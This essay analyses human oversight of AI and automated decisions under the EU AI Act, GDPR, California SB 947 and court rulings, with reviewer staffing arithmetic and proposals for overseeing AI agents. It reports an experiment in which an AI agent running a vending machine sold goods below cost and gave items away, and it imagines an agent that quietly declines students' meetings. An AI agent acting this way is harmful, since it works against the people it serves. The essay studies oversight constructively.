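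Gardhouse and colleagues argue more convincingly that the monitoring duty depends on what the instructions contain. If the software company writes only "monitor performance regularly", the employer can comply with very little effort.

### A duty to act, or only the ability?

Article 14(4) requires that overseers "are enabled" to do the five things it lists. It does not require them to override anything or look at every output. The main exception is the two-person check for remote biometric identification.

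The employer must appoint an overseer, monitor the tool and suspend it when necessary. But these duties concern the system as a whole, so the software company and the employer could both comply with Articles 14 and 26 while the tool sent refusals that nobody had read.

Baum and Laux regard this as the nature of oversight, not a gap in the law. They compare someone who must approve each output to a gate, and an overseer to a switch that can redirect the process. They also consider an overseer who watches and deliberately does nothing. This overseer makes no causal difference to the output but is not idle, because they would have stopped it if it had been faulty. Similarly, a lifeguard protects swimmers by watching them, even on an afternoon when nobody needs rescuing.

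An obvious objection to relying on a power to override a system is that staff may not use it. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, compared tax records with the income that welfare recipients had reported, and often sent out debt notices when the figures differed. Employees were formally responsible for checking the notices, but the EDPS reports that many processed them without a proper review because internal policies and performance targets rewarded volume over accuracy. People received wrongful debts even though, by the EDPS's account, staff had the theoretical power to override the system and understood it well enough to do so.

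The objection is a good one, but it does not show that the law should require a human act for every output. Robodebt's employees already had to review the notices, and under the same targets an additional compulsory signature would probably not have improved their review. The scheme lacked people who were ready to use their power. This is consistent with Baum and Laux's definition of an overseer, which requires systematic preparation. The word "effectively" in Article 14(1) also gives a regulator grounds to object to a power that staff could never realistically use.

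A record with no interventions can come from an attentive overseer of a faultless system or an inattentive overseer of a faulty one. Telling them apart requires finding out what each overseer would do when something goes wrong.

### Four conditions, applied to one overseer

Sterz and colleagues start from the purpose of oversight, which they take to be reducing risk, and ask what a person needs in order to do that. They identify four conditions:

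- **Causal power**: the person can actually change the system or its effects.
- **Epistemic access**: the person knows enough about the situation, including what could go wrong and what would prevent it.
- **Self-control**: the person can decide on any of the available actions and carry it out.
- **Fitting intentions**: the person wants to reduce the risks, while giving suitable weight to other people's interests.

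Suppose the warehouse employer puts its recruitment manager in charge of the scoring tool. The manager can reopen any refusal, but only the IT director can pause the tool. The manager therefore has causal power over individual cases but not over a pattern of refusals. Because the tool sends refusals by itself, the manager also needs to be able to hold them before they go out. Power over individual cases would be enough for some other systems. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a tool that advises a university admissions committee, where the overseer may only need to disregard a recommendation and report the problem to the provider.

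The manager sees weekly selection rates by sex and age group, but not for people with career gaps. An overseer does not need perfect knowledge, but this manager lacks the most important fact, and so does not realize that a refusal should be reopened, despite knowing how to do it.

An overseer's self-control depends heavily on the job. Sterz and colleagues count oversight as ineffective if the task is so dull that a normal person's mind will wander. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while the safety driver was watching a television show on a phone. The EDPS recounts that investigators criticised Uber as well as the driver, because Uber's system did too little to ensure that the driver paid attention. Similarly, a recruitment manager who looks at normal figures every Monday for a year may stop reading them carefully. An alert when a figure changes sharply would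 help, as would rotating the task among several people.

The manager's intentions are also a problem, because the manager receives a bonus for filling vacancies within two weeks and would probably lose it by pausing the tool. Sterz and colleagues describe a similar conflict, in which one person has to invite only the best candidates and also correct unfairness. If the only way to correct it is to invite candidates who look weaker on paper, the person cannot do both jobs well.

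The employer could change the bonus or ask someone outside recruitment to review the overall pattern. Baum and Laux recommend the second approach when the person closest to the decisions cannot be independent. They would leave individual cases to that person and have others review aggregate results and check legal compliance.

According to Sterz and colleagues, anyone who meets the first three conditions is morally responsible for reducing the risk, so an effective overseer is a morally responsible person with fitting intentions. On this account, the manager is not morally responsible for failing to pause the tool, because they cannot pause it and do not know that a pause is needed. Sterz and colleagues caution that this is not a theory of legal responsibility.

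Most of the conditions match something in the Act. The power to override or stop the system gives the overseer causal power, and the duties on understanding and interpretation provide knowledge. Almost nothing in the Act corresponds to the condition on intentions. Sterz and colleagues suggest that the Act's large penalties encourage compliance, but those penalties fall on the companies, so they will affect the manager's intentions only if the employer changes the bonus in response. A regulator might argue that "necessary support" includes freedom from conflicting targets, although this is not clear from the wording.

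The four conditions also don't specify how much power or knowledge is sufficient. Sterz and colleagues left this vague on purpose, since an overseer of a factory robot and an overseer of a credit-scoring system need different things. Their framework is good for identifying what an oversight arrangement lacks, but less useful for deciding whether one that looks adequate is good enough.

### Forty people or four

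Time pressure affects several of these conditions, because a person in a hurry learns less about each case and may not be able to act before an output takes effect.

Suppose a system makes 600 decisions an hour and a proper review takes four minutes. The number of reviewers needed is

600 × 4 / 60 = 40.

This assumes that they never pause. If each person reviews for 45 minutes of every hour, the organisation needs 54 people.

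An organisation with only four reviewers has 240 minutes of review time an hour. If it makes 600 decisions in that hour, the reviewers can check all of them for 24 seconds each, or review 60 properly for four minutes each and leave the other 540 unreviewed.

Whether 24 seconds is enough depends on the task. The EDPS contrasts checking that a photograph shows a person driving with deciding whether it shows a traffic offence. The first might take a few seconds, but the second calls for judgment. In 24 seconds, a recruiter cannot read a CV, compare it with the job description and consider whether the score makes sense.

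Reviewing one in ten decisions properly is usually better, but its main use is to reveal faults so that someone can correct the system. It does little for the individuals affected, because most errors fall outside the sample. If 2% of the decisions are wrong, the system makes 12 errors an hour. A random sample will contain about one of them, and the other 11 will take effect unreviewed.

Each faulty decision has a one-in-ten chance of being in the reviewers' sample, so after 29 faulty decisions the chance that the reviewers have seen none is 0.9²⁹, or just under 5%. If a fault affects 5% of decisions, the system makes 29 faulty ones in about an hour. If it affects one in a thousand, this takes about 48 hours of operation. The reviewers still have to recognise the fault when they see it.

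An organisation can improve on random sampling by sending reviewers the most doubtful decisions. Sterz and colleagues suggest software that sets aside applicants whose evaluation was obviously fair, leaving fewer for the overseer. However, a fault this software cannot detect may never reach a person, so it would be sensible to keep part of the sample random, perhaps 15 of the 60.

Slowing the system down is another option. If the 600 decisions are a single batch of job applications, four people can review all of them in ten hours, and few applicants would mind waiting a day or two. Delay is much harder for a system that blocks suspicious card payments, because customers are waiting at the till.

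Full review may also be less burdensome than it seems. If a recruiter without software needs ten minutes for each application, handling 600 an hour would take 100 people, so having 40 people review every output still saves 60% of the labour. If a recruiter without software needs only five minutes, the saving falls to 20%, which may be too little to justify buying the software.

The Act sets no minimum review time or ratio of staff to decisions, but oversight must be commensurate with the risk, and overseers must have the necessary support. An employer whose own training material recommends four minutes per application would struggle to explain why it allowed 24 seconds. For irreversible decisions, such as giving a patient a dangerous dose of a drug, reviewing only one in ten would be very hard to justify.

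### Systems that take many steps

An AI agent pursues a goal through a series of actions, using tools such as email or a calendar, with limited human supervision. The warehouse employer might replace its scoring tool with an agent that reads applications, asks for missing documents, contacts referees, books interviews and sends refusals. If the agent handles 20 applicants an hour and takes 30 steps for each, it takes 600 steps an hour. If each step took four minutes to review, the employer would again need 40 reviewers to check them all.

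Small errors also accumulate. If each step is right 99% of the time and errors are independent, about 74% of applicants will get through all 30 steps without an error. Many of these errors will be harmless, but a reviewer looking at one step may not be able to tell which.

Gardhouse and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with an experiment in which Anthropic's model Claude ran a small office vending machine. The agent found suppliers and stocked drinks that employees wanted, but it also sold metal cubes below cost and gave steep discounts to people who asked. An improved version did much better at Anthropic, but at the *Wall Street Journal*'s offices it lost more than $1,000 and gave away a PlayStation 5. Much of the loss built up over many small sales and discounts that might each have looked acceptable. The tests illustrate this kind of failure, but they are poor evidence of how often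 agents fail now, because they took place in 2025 and agents have improved since.

According to the paper, Article 14(4) assumes that people can follow what a system is doing in real time and can halt or reverse its actions, which is difficult with agents. Agents may work faster than anyone can follow, sometimes alongside other agents. An emergency shutdown requires someone to specify in advance which events should trigger it, which is hard for a system meant to handle new situations. Restoring an earlier state requires a safe state to return to, and some actions are irreversible. If another company built the underlying model, the company that sells the agent may also know too little about the model to explain the agent's behaviour to an overseer.

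The point about shutdowns is weaker than the others. It applies to automatic triggers, but Article 14(4) requires a control that a person can use, and a person does not need a complete list of emergencies to use it. The person must still notice the emergency in time, which is the main difficulty with a fast agent. The point about reversal is stronger. Pressing "stop" prevents the recruiting agent from sending more refusals but does not retract those that applicants have already read.

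Article 14 also covers only high-risk agents. The recruiting agent is high-risk because employers use it for hiring. A general office assistant that reads a manager's email and makes purchases may not fall into any high-risk category.

One reply is that people can oversee an agent before it acts. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the person in charge should write down the agent's purposes, what it may and may not do, the values it should take into account, and when it must hand over to a human. The agent then works within these limits. Afterwards, the person reviews a record of its actions and revises the limits before the next round.

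The employer could let its recruiting agent request documents and book interviews freely, but require a person to approve every refusal. The agent would also have to hand over any application that mentioned illness or caring for a relative. Even if it proposed to refuse all 20 applicants an hour, reviewing the refusals would take 80 minutes, so deciding in advance which steps need review would cut the number of people needed from 40 to two.

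The employer would also need to enforce the limits. Its email system could block unapproved refusals, so that the employer does not have to rely on the agent to obey an instruction not to send them. Baum and colleagues envisage both instructions and external blocks of this kind, along with limits built into the agent itself.

Some harms are still hard to anticipate. Baum and colleagues imagine an agent that manages a research leader's correspondence and declines low-priority meetings. Students tend to ask at short notice, so the agent has a good reason to decline each of their requests. But over a week, the students lose most of their supervision, which the leader would never have wanted. A rule about individual meetings would not prevent this. The leader has to include mentoring among the values the agent should respect, or notice the pattern when reading the week's record.

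Baum and colleagues argue that their approach is compatible with Article 14(4), because a readable record helps overseers monitor the agent and the handover rules help them intervene. They present it as a complement to live oversight. Article 14 seems to allow no more than that, because Article 14(1) requires effective oversight while the system is in use. An employer that wrote excellent rules but had no means of stopping the agent would probably not comply.

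They also take seriously the objection that written rules and inspection records may create an illusion of control, since a company could produce both without anyone really supervising the agent. They answer that a careful reader could recognise the illusion, but they do not claim that it would never occur.

More importantly, Baum and colleagues concede that current agents do not seem to meet their conditions. A person must be able to express the limits as reasons and not only as a list of rules, compare the agent's record with those limits, and change them in a way that reliably affects its behaviour. Where oversight in advance is necessary but an agent cannot meet these conditions, they recommend postponing its use. They leave open whether using it anyway would breach Article 14, since that would depend on the case. Like Gardhouse and colleagues, they doubt that people can effectively oversee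 today's agents, but they think that Article 14 could accommodate better ones.

### How to test whether oversight works

A regulator or auditor could check compliance with a list of questions, such as whether the overseer has been trained and whether there is a stop button. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, see the appeal of checklists, which are cheap and already used by auditors. But an organisation could satisfy every item without reducing any risk, and the recruitment manager with the two-week bonus would pass many such checks.

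The alternative is an experiment in which overseers supervise the system for a set period while researchers measure whether they notice bad outputs, intervene when necessary and override the right decisions. This would also help to distinguish attentive overseers from inattentive ones. For example, an employer could add invented applications with known errors to the normal queue and check how each overseer handles them.

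Such a test need not be enormous, but a very small one shows little. If an overseer catches all 10 planted errors, their true catch rate could plausibly be as low as about 74%, at the 95% confidence level. If they catch all of 20, that lower limit rises to about 86%. The test should also include correct outputs, since an overseer who rejects everything will catch every planted error. It shows only whether people catch the kinds of error that the testers thought to plant.

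Langer and colleagues list further difficulties. Experiments need specialists, and results from one workplace may not apply to another. It is unclear how often an organisation should repeat them, for example whether to do so after each software update or change of staff. In some areas, such as fairness, people disagree about what the right answer is. They suggest combining the methods, with an experiment where a checklist does not give a clear result. This seems sensible, but the risk of serious harm should also be a reason for an experiment, because even a perfect checklist is weak evidence in such cases.

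Technical standards may eventually settle some of these questions. Once the Commission has published the reference of a harmonised European standard in the EU's *Official Journal*, a provider that follows the standard is presumed to comply with the requirements it covers. Using the standard is voluntary, and Sterz and colleagues point out that courts can still examine whether the oversight is effective.

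The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC originally planned to cover human oversight, logging and transparency together in EN 18229-1. VDE's *Human oversight for high‑risk AI systems* (2026), an article from a German engineering association, still described this plan in February. The draft of Part 1 that the bodies circulated for comment in May, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), covers only logging. Human oversight now has a separate draft, prEN 18229-3, which the German standards institute published on 7 August as DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). The German consultation ran until 7 October. As a draft, prEN 18229-3 does not create a presumption of compliance.

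Judging by its contents list, the new draft appears to address many of the problems described here, including how quickly a person must react, cases where real-time intervention is technically infeasible, and overload. It deals separately with disregarding, overriding and reversing an output, and with reaching a safe state. It includes testing for automation bias, which goes beyond the awareness that Article 14 mentions. Its three categories of oversight are continuous monitoring, intervention after an alert, and retrospective review. If the final standard keeps these categories, it will support the view that oversight does not always require a person to act on each output.

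Gardhouse and colleagues report that the standards for high-risk systems were due in the last quarter of 2026, and that their delay was a key reason for postponing the high-risk duties. Until a harmonised standard is in place, providers will have to decide for themselves what effective oversight requires and keep evidence that their oversight works.

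## Checking an output before acting on it

Weekly monitoring can reveal that a hiring tool is unfair to carers, but too late for a carer it has already rejected. To protect her, someone has to check her result before it takes effect.

Critical review before effect means that a person checks a particular output against other information before anyone acts on it. Suppose the warehouse tool scores an applicant 31 out of 100 and recommends rejecting her. A recruiter reviews that output by comparing her CV with the job description and judging whether 31 makes sense. Just looking at the score and clicking "confirm" is approval without review. A manager who studies the weekly figures is monitoring the tool, but that does not show whether this applicant should have had an interview.

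A reviewer needs to see something that would look different if the output were wrong, and this matters as much as how carefully they look. Suppose a recruiter's software misread a CV and dropped a job that the applicant held for six years. The screen may then show the note "short employment history" beside the score. The note seems to support the score, but it repeats the same mistake, which the recruiter could discover only from the CV or the applicant.

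### Five wrong hits in six

Some of the most detailed European rules on such a review come from *Ligue des droits humains* (C-817/19), a 2022 judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union. A Belgian human rights group had challenged Belgium's law implementing a 2016 EU directive on passenger data. Under the directive, airlines send booking details for flights between the EU and other countries to a "passenger information unit" in the member state concerned. The unit's software compares these details with databases of wanted people and objects, and with criteria the unit has set in advance to identify possible terrorists and serious criminals.

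A staff member must then review each positive result, or "hit", individually and "by non-automated means". The unit may pass the passenger's data to the police or another authority only if this review confirms the hit.

The Court cited European Commission figures showing that, in 2018 and 2019, reviewers rejected the hits for at least five out of every six passengers the software had identified.

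With so many wrong hits, even a weak reviewer can reduce the number of errors. If five-sixths of the hits are wrong, a reviewer who catches more than a fifth of the wrong ones leaves fewer errors than there would be without review, even if they also reject every correct hit. But this calculation counts all errors equally, which no police force would do, since rejecting a correct hit may mean missing a terrorist. The five-in-six figure also comes from the reviewers' own verdicts, so it does not show how often they cleared someone dangerous.

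The Court still upheld the directive, partly because the software had helped to identify passengers who posed a risk. But it held that the system's suitability "essentially depends on the proper functioning" of the human check. That check was therefore part of what made the system lawful. The Court also read so many conditions into the directive that one commentary on the case is titled *A Directive altered beyond recognition*.

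Member states must give reviewers clear and precise rules, and the unit must set objective criteria for judging whether a hit really points to someone who may be involved in terrorism or serious crime. If the review leaves no reasonable suspicion, or staff have reason to believe the software's results are discriminatory, the unit must not pass the data on. It must keep records of both the human review and the automated processing. When the police decide what to do, they must consider the reviewer's conclusion and, where applicable, prefer it to the software's.

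Criteria help reviewers much more than an instruction to be careful. A rule that a matching name is not enough without a matching date of birth, for example, gives reviewers something to check and makes different reviewers more likely to treat the same passenger alike. The Court also expects reviewers to exclude discrimination, but criteria help less with this because discrimination usually shows only across many hits.

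The directive allows only "pre-determined" criteria. The Court held that this rules out self-learning systems that can change their criteria, or the criteria's weights, without human intervention or review. It added that such systems could make the individual review redundant, because it might be impossible to understand why a program had produced a particular hit. A passenger who suspected discrimination might then have no effective way to challenge the result in court.

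This argument is strongest when a hit means only that a booking resembles those of, say, drug couriers. If nobody can tell which features of the booking produced the resemblance, the reviewer cannot test them, and the booking contains little other evidence. The argument is weaker when the reviewer has good evidence of their own. A recruiter who cannot see why the tool gave 31 points can still read the CV and judge the applicant independently.

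The scope of the exclusion is also unclear. A model that engineers train once and then leave unchanged does not alter its own criteria, so it may fall outside the Court's wording. But it can be just as hard to understand as a model that keeps changing, so the Court's reasoning about opacity would apply to it too.

### Two people and one screen

The AI Act requires at least two people to check a match from a remote biometric identification system, such as software that compares faces from a street camera with a database. Article 14(5), in the European Commission's consolidated text, forbids a deployer to act on the match unless they have "separately verified and confirmed" it. They must have the necessary competence, training and authority. This duty will apply from December 2027, along with the others for Annex III systems.

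Law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum are exempt from the two-person requirement only if EU or national law considers it disproportionate. But in these fields a false match can lead to arrest or detention. A government could perhaps justify the exception for a busy border crossing, where an officer has seconds to act and can ask the traveller for a passport. It would be much harder to justify for a detective who has a week to study a photograph.

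If a law uses the exception, Article 14(5) does not set a lower number of reviewers in place of two, but the general duty of effective oversight still applies. A court might well expect at least one human review, because the Court required individual human review in the passenger case, which also concerned policing and borders. However, that judgment interpreted a different law.

Two reviewers help most when they make different mistakes. Suppose each accepts 20 of every 100 false matches. If their mistakes are unrelated, both accept the same one in 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of cases, so a second reviewer cuts the number that get through from 20 to 4.

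Now suppose both reviewers look at the same two photographs, and 15 of the 100 false matches involve people so alike that anyone comparing those photographs would accept them. Each reviewer accepts these 15, plus 5 of the other 85 by chance. On average, both accept the 15 and only 0.3 of the others, so about 15 false matches get through and the second reviewer stops 5 errors instead of 16.

A confident machine result can have the same effect as a close resemblance. If the screen shows a 98% match, both reviewers may defer to it. *Automation bias and errors* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000) compared two-person crews with people working alone. The crews were just as likely as people working alone to follow a wrong automated instruction that other information contradicted, and to miss a problem that the automated devices had failed to report. Training about automation bias reduced the first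 kind of error but not the second.

Article 14(5) requires the two people to verify a match separately. This should discourage one from deferring to the other, but it does not stop both from deferring to the software. An organisation could make the second check more useful by giving the second person different evidence, such as another photograph or information about where the suspect was that day. It could also show that person the camera image beside six similar faces, without revealing which one the software chose.

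Requiring two confirmations also blocks more correct matches. If each reviewer wrongly rejects 5% of them, and their mistakes are unrelated, the pair will block almost 10%. That may be acceptable when a match leads to an arrest, but less so when the police are looking for a missing child.

### From investigation to corroboration in California

California's SB 947, the No Robo Bosses Act, forbids employers to rely solely on an automated system when they discipline or dismiss someone. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. Its duty to review outputs became considerably weaker while the bill was before the legislature.

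The March 2026 draft applied whenever an output assisted such a decision. It required a reviewer to conduct an "independent investigation" and compile supporting information, according to the Senate Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection Committee's bill analysis, *SB 947* (2026). By 10 June, the duty covered only employers that "primarily" relied on the output, though the investigation still had to be independent, according to the Assembly Committee on Labor and Employment's *SB 947* (2026). The versions collected in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) show that the last amendment removed the investigation requirement.

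The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), requires a human to "corroborate the decision" with the data behind the output or other relevant information. The other information may include a supervisor's evaluations, personnel files, the employee's work, peer reviews and witness interviews. Because of the word "or", the employer may use the data behind the output alone.

Sen. Jerry McNerney's office also changed how it described the bill. It promised "independent verification" in *CA Senate Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026* (2026), its release when the Senate first passed the bill, but only "oversight and verification" in *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026* (2026), its release on the final vote.

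The last amendment also narrowed the bill in other ways. Earlier versions covered independent contractors and "deactivation", which means locking a worker out of an app. The Act covers only employees, so it would not help drivers like those in the Dutch Uber case if they are contractors. Earlier versions would also have let workers obtain the evidence that the reviewer compiled. Employees will now be entitled only to a description of their own data that the system used, so they may never learn what the reviewer checked.

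*No Robo Bosses Act* (SmarterArticles, 2026) uses an Amazon warehouse in Baltimore to raise the question of whether a reviewer who has only the machine's own figures can corroborate anything. In 2018 a lawyer for the company wrote that its system tracked each worker's productivity and generated warnings and dismissals without input from supervisors. The system's measures included how long a worker's scanner sat idle. Amazon later denied that it dismissed people automatically and said supervisors could override the process.

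A reviewer who sees only a productivity score has nothing to compare it with, and such a review would not satisfy the Act, which refers to the data behind the output. With the scanner log, the reviewer can check whether the system added up the idle minutes correctly and attributed them to the right person. But the reviewer cannot tell from the log whether the worker was resting or helping an injured colleague.

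Sometimes the data behind an output is very good evidence. *SB 947* (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2026) describes delivery vans whose AI cameras penalised drivers when other cars cut in front of them. A reviewer who watched the footage could see what had happened. Independently investigating every such case might add little, which supports business groups' complaint that the bill would impose "significant compliance burdens".

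In other cases the data itself is the problem. The Senate committee's analysis describes the case of a Mr Diallo, who worked in a Los Angeles office. His former manager had not renewed his contract in a new computer system, which then treated him as an ex-employee and cancelled his access. Two people escorted him out, and he lost three weeks' pay before his employer found the cause. A reviewer who checked the dismissal against that system would have found a lapsed contract, but asking his current manager might have exposed the mistake the same day.

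The final wording therefore allows a proper check in the van case, but also a useless one in Diallo's. CDF Labor Law's *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026), an article for employers, advises that a manager will need to review evaluations, personnel files and the other listed material. This goes beyond what the statute requires, but it is sensible advice, because once someone shows that the employer used an automated system for the decision, the employer must prove either that it did not primarily rely on the system or that it complied with the Act.

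The Act also bars an employer from using an output to discipline or dismiss an employee if the employer cannot corroborate the output, or if the reviewer concludes that it is inaccurate, incomplete or misleading.

### People who sign their own work

A lawyer who asks a chatbot for legal research has no separate reviewer. The lawyer adopts the output, signs the document and is responsible for it. Cornerstone Barristers' *Decision making machines* (2026), a set of slides for public lawyers, lists "the AI-generated claim form" among AI's short-term effects on their work.

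In *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* (2025), a barrister's written argument in a homeless man's claim cited five cases that did not exist. The barrister denied using AI, and the High Court in London did not decide whether that was true. The court considered the case together with a claim against a bank, in which 18 of 45 cited cases did not exist. The client in that claim had done the research with AI, and the solicitor had relied on it without checking.

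The court held that lawyers who use AI for research must check the results against authoritative sources, such as official law reports, before using them in their work. Lawyers who rely on AI research done by somebody else have the same duty. The court referred the lawyers in the case to their regulators.

Case citations are unusually easy to check, because searching a good outside source takes a minute or two and nearly always shows whether the case exists. Asking the same chatbot whether the case is real would not be a check. Someone also has to read the judgment, because a real case may not support the point for which the lawyer cites it.

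California's 2026 legislation seems to differ from the approach in England, where a lawyer may let AI prepare a draft and then check it. The California legislation bars lawyers from handing core legal work such as drafting briefs to AI, according to a summary from the Governor's office in Newsroom America's *Newsom Signs First-in-the-Nation AI Worker and Consumer Protections* (2026). A clear advantage of such a ban is that a lawyer who has to construct an argument will probably understand it better than one who only reads it. But a lawyer can write every sentence of a brief and still copy an invented case into it, so the ban does not replace the duty to check.

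The same summary describes a protection for clinicians more than a duty. The new laws ensure that doctors and other licensed providers can use their own professional judgment when AI is involved in a patient's care. This could protect, for example, a doctor who feels a lump that the software's assessment does not mention, in a hospital that expects staff to follow the software. The protection does not require the doctor to examine the patient, and a clinician who is free to disagree with the software can also be wrong, as the dermatology trial of CORA showed.

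Since long before AI, British officials have had a duty to ask the right question and take reasonable steps to get the information needed to answer it. Lord Diplock explained this duty in a 1976 case in the House of Lords, then the United Kingdom's highest court. Tameside council, near Manchester, had dropped its predecessor's plan to end selective schooling, and a minister ordered it to carry the plan out. The judges ruled against the minister.

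The law firm Browne Jacobson's *AI in local decision making* applies this duty to councils that use AI. A council may struggle to defend its decision if it cannot explain where important inputs came from, or how relevant and reliable they are. For example, a housing officer might rely on an AI summary of an 80-page file, and the summary might omit a doctor's letter about the applicant's epilepsy. Even if the officer asked the right question, a court could find that reasonable steps included opening the medical documents.

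The duty is usually not very demanding. Courts generally let the authority decide how much to investigate, and intervene only if no reasonable authority could have thought the inquiries sufficient. The officer could argue that the council had tested the summaries on hundreds of files and rarely found an omission.

Courts may expect more inquiry when the consequences are severe. *The Tameside Duty Under the Adults At Risk Policy* (Kumar-Banerjee, 2026) discusses a 2025 High Court judgment on immigration detention. It suggests that the Home Secretary has a stricter duty of inquiry when there is initial evidence that a person has severe mental health issues. An official who sees such evidence in an AI summary should therefore look further. But if the summary omits it, the official may not realise that the stricter duty applies, so an authority that uses summaries for detention decisions needs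 a way to find such evidence in the original file.

### What a real check needs

| Duty | What the person must consult | When the check fails | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air passenger judgment | The passenger's data, using objective review criteria | No reasonable suspicion remains, or the results seem discriminatory | The unit may not pass the data on |
| AI Act, Article 14(5) | Not specified | Fewer than two people confirm the match | The deployer may not act on it |
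| SB 947 | The data behind the output, or other relevant information | The employer cannot corroborate the output, or the reviewer finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading | The employer may not use it |
| *Ayinde* | Authoritative legal sources | The lawyer cannot confirm the research | The lawyer may not rely on it |
| *Tameside* | Information that reasonable steps would produce | The official has too little to answer the question | A court may set the decision aside |

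All five duties require someone to carry out the check before the output or decision takes effect, and all attach a consequence to failure. Four also specify, at least loosely, what the person must consult besides the output. Article 14(5) does not, although "verified" would mean little if a reviewer could just reread the system's result.

The person also needs to know what would count as an error. The passenger judgment is the most explicit about this because it requires written criteria. A manager deciding whether a productivity score is "misleading" probably needs such criteria, though a lawyer checking a citation hardly does.

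Records are less common. The Court requires them for passenger reviews, and Article 12 of the AI Act requires a biometric system's logs to identify the people who verified each match. A log of names and times can show that two people entered a confirmation, but not what they compared. A short note of what the reviewer consulted would be better evidence and would take less time than the review itself.

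None of these duties helps the woman who applied to the warehouse. The duties for passengers and for faces captured on camera do not apply to her, SB 947's review duty does not cover hiring, and a private employer has no *Tameside* duty. The AI Act will require someone to oversee the hiring tool, but not to read her application before the refusal is sent. Unless the employer chooses to have someone read it first, she will have to ask for a human review afterwards.

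## Human review at the request of the person affected

By the time the warehouse applicant asks for a review, her rejection has taken effect and the employer may have hired someone else. Nobody will look at her application again unless she asks. But she can explain her circumstances to the reviewer, such as the two-year gap in her CV, which she usually cannot do when a recruiter checks scores before they go out.

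Under the EU guidelines on Article 22 of the GDPR, reviewers should consider any information the person adds. Running the software again and reporting the same score does not count as a review.

### Five versions of the right

When an organisation automates a decision on the basis of consent or a contract, Article 22(3) of the GDPR entitles the person affected to obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. If a statute authorises the automation, that statute must provide its own safeguards. Article 22C of the UK GDPR, in force since February 2026, is similar but covers every significant decision that is solely automated. It also requires organisations to give people information about these decisions.

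The European Union's Platform Work Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), creates rights for people who work through apps such as Uber, and its Consumer Credit Directive creates rights for people who apply for loans. Mondaq's *Consumer Credit Directive II* says that borrowers can get a clear explanation of how the lender assessed them, give their own view, and request a review of both the assessment and the lending decision.

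From 1 January 2027, people in Colorado will be able to request "meaningful human review and reconsideration" of an adverse decision, according to *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), the Colorado General Assembly's official summary of SB 26-189.

| Law | Who may ask | What triggers the right | Deadline | What the reviewer must be able to do | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
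| GDPR, Article 22(3) | The person concerned | A significant, solely automated decision based on consent or a contract | One month, or up to three for complex requests | Change the decision, under the EU guidelines | Decisions that another law authorises, with that law's own safeguards |
| UK GDPR, Article 22C | The person concerned | Any significant, solely automated decision | None in the article | Intervene; the article sets no further standard | None in the article |
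| Colorado SB 26-189 | Colorado residents, and others seeking opportunities there | An adverse decision that software materially influenced | 30 days for the explanation | Review the decision meaningfully and reconsider it | Reviews that are not commercially reasonable; some organisations that comply with other laws |
| Platform Work Directive | Platform workers, including the self-employed, or their representatives | A decision that software took or supported | Two weeks for a written reply | Not specified, but the platform must correct decisions that infringe rights | Workers who are also "business users" |
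| Consumer Credit Directive | Consumers applying for credit | A creditworthiness assessment that involves automated processing | None | Review the assessment and the decision | Mortgages and most loans above €100,000 |

Under both versions of the GDPR, there is no right to a review if a human was meaningfully involved in the original decision. The other three laws do not have this limit. The credit right applies whenever the assessment "involves automated processing", in the European Parliament's summary, so it still applies when a loan officer signs the decision. A courier can ask for a review even if a manager made the decision with the software's support.

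The Platform Work Directive goes furthest in combining human decision-making with later review. A human must make any decision to suspend or close an account, and the worker must receive written reasons by the day the decision takes effect. The worker can then request a review. However, the directive does not require a different person to conduct the review, and a manager who closed an account may be reluctant to admit that this was a mistake.

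The directive's deadline for replying to a worker can also fall after its deadline for correcting the decision. A platform must reply within two weeks of receiving a request, but it must correct a decision that infringed the worker's rights within two weeks of making that decision. If a driver complains ten days after a suspension, the platform can reply as late as day 24, although any correction was due on day 14.

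The exception for business users could be large. An earlier EU regulation on online platforms defines them as people who offer goods or services to consumers through a platform in a professional capacity. A genuinely self-employed driver might fit that description. The earlier regulation has its own rules on reasons and complaints, but such a driver would lose the directive's two-week deadline.

Cost is the main limit on the right to human review in Colorado. *Colorado Replaces Landmark AI Act* (Dupree and Bates, 2026) explains that organisations must offer a review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". A lender might argue that a $30 review is unreasonable for a loan on which it expects to earn $25. But if 20 of every 1,000 refused applicants ask for a review, the reviews cost $600, or 60 cents per refusal. The cost of the whole process seems a fairer test than the cost of one review,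 because otherwise people seeking small loans might never get a review.

### Many countries have not passed the laws

A directive requires member states to change their own laws, and until a state does so, people there generally cannot enforce the directive against a private company. Haász (2026) reports in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* that only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia met the Platform Work Directive's deadline of 2 December 2026. About ten other states had finished consultations or published work plans, and Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia already complied with parts of the directive.

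In *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*, Simet and Bacciarelli (2026) counted eight governments, including Germany's and Denmark's, that had not published a draft law by the day before the deadline. Stawiska (2026) reports in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery* that unions warn some countries plan to weaken their existing labour laws. The directive bars governments from using it to justify reducing platform workers' general level of protection.

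The Consumer Credit Directive is further along, but also late. States had to pass their laws by 20 November 2025 and apply them a year later. *Αιτιολογημένη γνώμη κατά Κύπρου και 15 κ-μ για μη κοινοποίηση μεταφοράς οδηγίας* (Κωστάκη, 2026) reports that on 1 October 2026 the European Commission was still calling on Cyprus and 15 other states to implement the directive fully. This formal request, called a reasoned opinion, is the last step before the Commission can take a state to court.

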